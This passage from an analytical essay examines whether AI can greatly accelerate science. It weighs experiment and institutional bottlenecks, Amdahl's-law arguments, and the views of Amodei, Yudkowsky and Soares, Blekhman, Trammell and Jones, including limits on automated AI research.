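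Moderna, however, had already removed many of the usual delays. The mumps vaccine took four years, and the same 145 days of waiting would have been only 10% of that time. A tenfold speed-up over the mumps vaccine is therefore just possible, but Moderna's programme could have been at most 2.4 times faster. Amodei compares against the pace of ordinary human research, which includes delays from slow institutions, so a tenfold speed-up is easier to reach.

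A forecast in years also limits how many slow experiments can follow one another.

| Experiment | Length of a round | Complete rounds in 5 years | Complete rounds in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse lifespan test | 3 years | 1 | 3 |
| Drug trial of the length Amodei assumes | 1 year | 5 | 10 |
| Lifespan test starting with 600-day-old mice | 16 months | 3 | 7 |
| Early signs of slow ageing, in mice treated from 4 to 12 months of age | 8 months | 7 | 15 |

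These counts include no time between rounds. At the 42-month pace of the Interventions Testing Program's 2021 cohort, only two lifespan rounds can be finished in ten years.

By comparison, 50 to 100 years is long enough for 16 to 33 three-year rounds. Five successive rounds would take 15 years, so if ageing researchers needed that many, they could not finish in ten years without a quicker measurement. This is why Amodei emphasises reliable biomarkers of ageing. He predicts that human lifespan could double within those 5 to 10 years, but concedes in a footnote that people may not know by then whether it has.

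### Insight as the serial part

Liang explains Amodei's tenfold figure differently, as the limit Amdahl's law gives when 10% of the work is serial insight. Liang assumes the 10% and cites no measurement of it. A 5% share would give a twentyfold limit and a 20% share a fivefold one, so the match with Amodei's figure is not evidence that the forecast is right.

Liang's 10% also refers to time spent on insight rather than waiting. If insight and unavoidable waits each took 10% of present calendar time and neither got faster, research could speed up at most fivefold.

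The explanation does not fit Amodei's own assumptions very well either. Liang argues that faster AI agents can shorten a chain of insights, though adding more agents cannot. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year's worth of insights in a few days. Amodei assumes AI will think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If insights took up 10% of the original duration, thinking even ten times as fast would cut that to 1%, which on its own would allow a hundredfold speed-up. Amodei's lower figure must therefore have another cause, and he points to experiments and equipment.

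The two also disagree about how discoveries depend on one another. Liang thinks each breakthrough requires understanding the last, whereas Amodei thinks many could happen in parallel. Most of Amodei's examples are tools, and biologists can often develop two tools independently. In a series of attempts to cure one disease, each attempt is more likely to depend on understanding the last, as Liang describes.

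### Thinking in place of experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect experiments to be a weaker limit. They argue this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book warning that superhuman AI could destroy humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, making it 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast. They accept that minds thinking 1,000 times as fast as ours might not produce technology 1,000 times as fast. But they argue that such minds would also find ways to spend less time on experiments, and they list six of them.

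| What the AI could do | Effect on the schedule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in existing observations | Removes a round | The observations must contain the answer |
| Find a faster test that is just as reliable | Shortens a round | Someone must know that the two tests agree |
| Run many quick but less reliable tests in parallel | Shortens a round | The tests must make different mistakes |
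| Combine many tests in one complicated experiment | Raises throughput, and sometimes removes a round | To remove a round, it must cover what later experiments would have tested |
| Build something that runs experiments faster, such as a bacterium that makes many drugs | Raises throughput and shortens handling | Building it must take less time than it saves |
| Build a device that works for any of the ten best guesses, and skip the tests | Removes a round | One design must cope with all the likely answers |

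Parallel tests can be very effective when their errors are independent. If each quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time. But if a drug changes a biomarker of ageing without lengthening life, all 25 tests of that biomarker would give the same wrong answer, and running 1,000 would not help.

Preparing for several answers works best when few questions are open. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, which ten designs can cover, but four questions have 16. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that engineers equipped GPS satellites to keep time both with and without Einstein's theory, but that was a single question with two possible answers.

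Yudkowsky and Soares's best example of answering questions by thought alone is general relativity. Astronomers first tested its prediction that the sun bends starlight in 1919, during an eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for that test, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. They say the wait was eight years, which fits better if counted from 1911, when Einstein first predicted the bending, than from 1915, when he finished the theory. His 1911 prediction was only half the right value, and he corrected it by working out the rest of the theory, without any eclipse data. The episode shows that thought can achieve a lot, but also that even a brilliant thinker's untested answer can be wrong.

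Biologists rarely have measurements as precise as those Einstein had of Mercury, or a theory with as little room for adjustment as his. McCarty, in reply to Amodei, points out that they often cannot predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene. McCarty hopes that computer models of whole cells will eventually replace many experiments, but thinks that building these models will first require many more measurements of real cells.

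Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers test constantly because each test takes little time or effort, while the designers of a probe plan for years and equip it with general-purpose instruments that scientists can use to answer questions nobody has thought of yet. This is a good example of how people can get by with fewer rounds of experiments when each round takes a lot of time and effort. Such planning doesn't shorten the flight, though, and questions that need a different instrument have to wait for another probe. Their other main example, the Human Genome Project, favours their argument because most of its sequencing could run in parallel.

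They give no figure for the overall speed-up. If fixed waits take up 40% of a programme's present calendar time, a hundredfold speed-up would require cutting them to less than 1% of that time, so the AI would have to eliminate more than 97% of the waiting. For a fivefold speed-up, it would have to eliminate at least half.

### Institutions and instruments

The biologist Ran Blekhman thinks people expect too much of AI too soon, and in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists delays that today's AI does little to shorten. Winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission, and many proposals need years of revision first. Researchers also wait for ethics approval, data-sharing agreements, visas and peer review, and spend time breeding mice and recruiting patients. If reading papers and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project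 by less than 5%.

That 5% is an illustration, like Liang's 10%. Blekhman and Amodei could both be right, because Blekhman describes AI that reads, analyses and suggests, whereas Amodei expects AI to run the whole research process.

Most of the delays on Blekhman's list do not depend on nature. Suppose the invented drug programme, which has a critical path of 172 weeks, also had to wait 65 weeks for a grant. With enough laboratories, it would take 237 weeks. Blekhman would like funders to decide within four weeks, which would cut the total to 176 weeks and make the programme 1.35 times as fast. By comparison, for a team that already had four laboratories, adding more made the original programme at most 1.05 times as fast. A team that applies for its next grant while the current one is still running would gain less from faster decisions, because that wait is not on its critical path.

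Blekhman's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that research will speed up quickly. But it also implies that reform could achieve a lot, because the more of today's research time is spent on paperwork, the smaller the share spent waiting for natural processes.

Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company built its own animal facility, got protocols approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. These changes remove queues and approvals from each round, but a one-day experiment cannot show what a drug does to a mouse over three years.

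Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory puts more weight on access to the physical world. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben asks what would hold science back if AI outperformed people at nearly all scientific work done on a computer. Particle accelerators have limited beam time, telescopes have limited observing schedules, and specimens need preparation and safety reviews.

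Many of these limits are shortages of capacity. A second beamline would shorten the queue for the first, though building it might take years. Other limits are harder to relieve, because nobody can make a rare event happen or recover a missed observation. According to DeBardeleben, robotic laboratories help most where specimens and procedures are standard, and much less in field campaigns or at large facilities.

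DeBardeleben accepts that better AI would also choose and interpret experiments better, but argues that it could not supply a measurement that nobody had made. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree and still reply that a clever enough AI would need far fewer measurements, so the dispute is about how many are needed.

Mathematics shows how fast research can go when it needs no physical measurements. DeBardeleben cites a public table of the largest known networks that satisfy certain limits on their connections. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors set 192 new records, improving 80 of the table's 126 entries. This burst coincided with the arrival of AI systems that can search for and check such networks, though comparisons with earlier years are rough because the table's history is incomplete.

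### Research on AI itself

AI research does not have to wait for mice or other animals to grow, and some forecasters expect it to speed up far more than biology. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software and the improved AI makes further improvements faster, without needing better hardware.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models of this loop leave out a limit, because they assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion however many there are already. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because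 they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

Trammell calls the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining research "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the technology for using them all at once. There are then three possibilities:

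- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds and progress can accelerate explosively.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

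Trammell sees limits on both experiments and coordination in AI research. Training a model involves many calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. Agents also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one model share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But AI agents can share notes and results instantly, so Trammell expects them to be much easier to coordinate than people.

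AI research is limited by how many experiments must run one after another. This limit is less fixed than the lifespan of a mouse because engineers can make faster chips, but until they do, it slows research in much the same way. If each new idea needed a three-month training run and built on the result of the last, a company could test only four in a row each year, however many agents it had.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is an early case study of an AI agent that spent several weeks on a problem in the design of AI models. About 90% of the elapsed time went on training or waiting in a queue for computers, so the project would have been at most 1.1 times as fast if the agent had thought instantly. More computers could have removed the queue, but the 90% figure combines queueing and training. If each took half of that time, removing the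 queue and the thinking time would have made the project 2.2 times as fast. The study covers one agent working on one problem, so other projects may differ a lot.

AI researchers can shorten training by testing ideas on small models first, but these surrogate measures may miss what matters most. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team that reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. The team found that the largest advances in algorithms had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate, so researchers could not simply have found them in small models and scaled them up. If that remains true, AI that comes up with many more ideas will still have to wait for large training runs to find the best ones.

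### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these disputes come from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do or how much risk regulators should take. Two are about how many rounds of experiments a programme needs and how well simulations and quick tests predict the results of slow experiments, both of which researchers could measure.

Trammell says that the limits on parallel research have "barely been studied" and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. They could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. They could also examine past improvements to NanoGPT. Improvements that work separately could have been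 developed in parallel, while those that work only in combination probably had to be developed one after another.

Such an experiment would reveal little about biology, but laboratories could study their own records in a similar way. For each experiment in a finished programme, they could note which earlier results its design depended on, then count the steps in the longest chain of dependent experiments. The A-Lab's records allow a small version of this analysis, in which 35 of its 41 reported successes needed no earlier result from the laboratory. But those were single syntheses, and developing a drug usually involves many more decisions.

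There is more evidence on prediction, but most of it is narrow. *Scaling Science* cites a model trained on old records of chemical syntheses, including failures. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by people. If attempts are independent, that cuts the average number needed for a success from 1.28 to 1.12, a useful but small gain. Structure predictors still perform poorly on the flexible parts of antibodies, and a protein-design study found many false positives when it used AlphaFold 3 to screen candidates. In ageing research, models trained on the blood of male mice wrongly predicted that two drugs would extend females' lives. Better AI may improve all of these predictions, but researchers will need some slow experiments to check.

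In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) tries to quantify bottlenecks in research by modelling progress as an average over many tasks, in which the slowest tasks count most. Earlier estimates by Jones and a colleague, covering hundreds of fields, suggest that the harmonic mean, which Amdahl's law also uses, is about right for the typical field. With that average and Jones's other assumptions, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers now do before a tenfold speed-up became possible, even if it did them infinitely well.

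If AI took over 90% of those tasks, progress in the same model could be up to 225 times as fast. That is far above the tenfold limit that Amdahl's law would give if the remaining tasks took 10% of the time. Jones's model gives a higher figure because a laboratory can move its budget to the remaining tasks, and each task's output rises in proportion to the money spent on it. But a larger budget does not make a mouse lifespan test finish sooner. The estimates also come from comparing the people on research teams, so they do not measure how much research time is spent waiting. Jones recommends measuring the model's inputs separately for each field, and expects much smaller gains where experiments make up a large share of the work.

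Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) similarly complains that almost nobody estimates how long a particular technology would take to develop with abundant AI. It recommends precisely defining a technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimating the time. Epoch AI could name only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.
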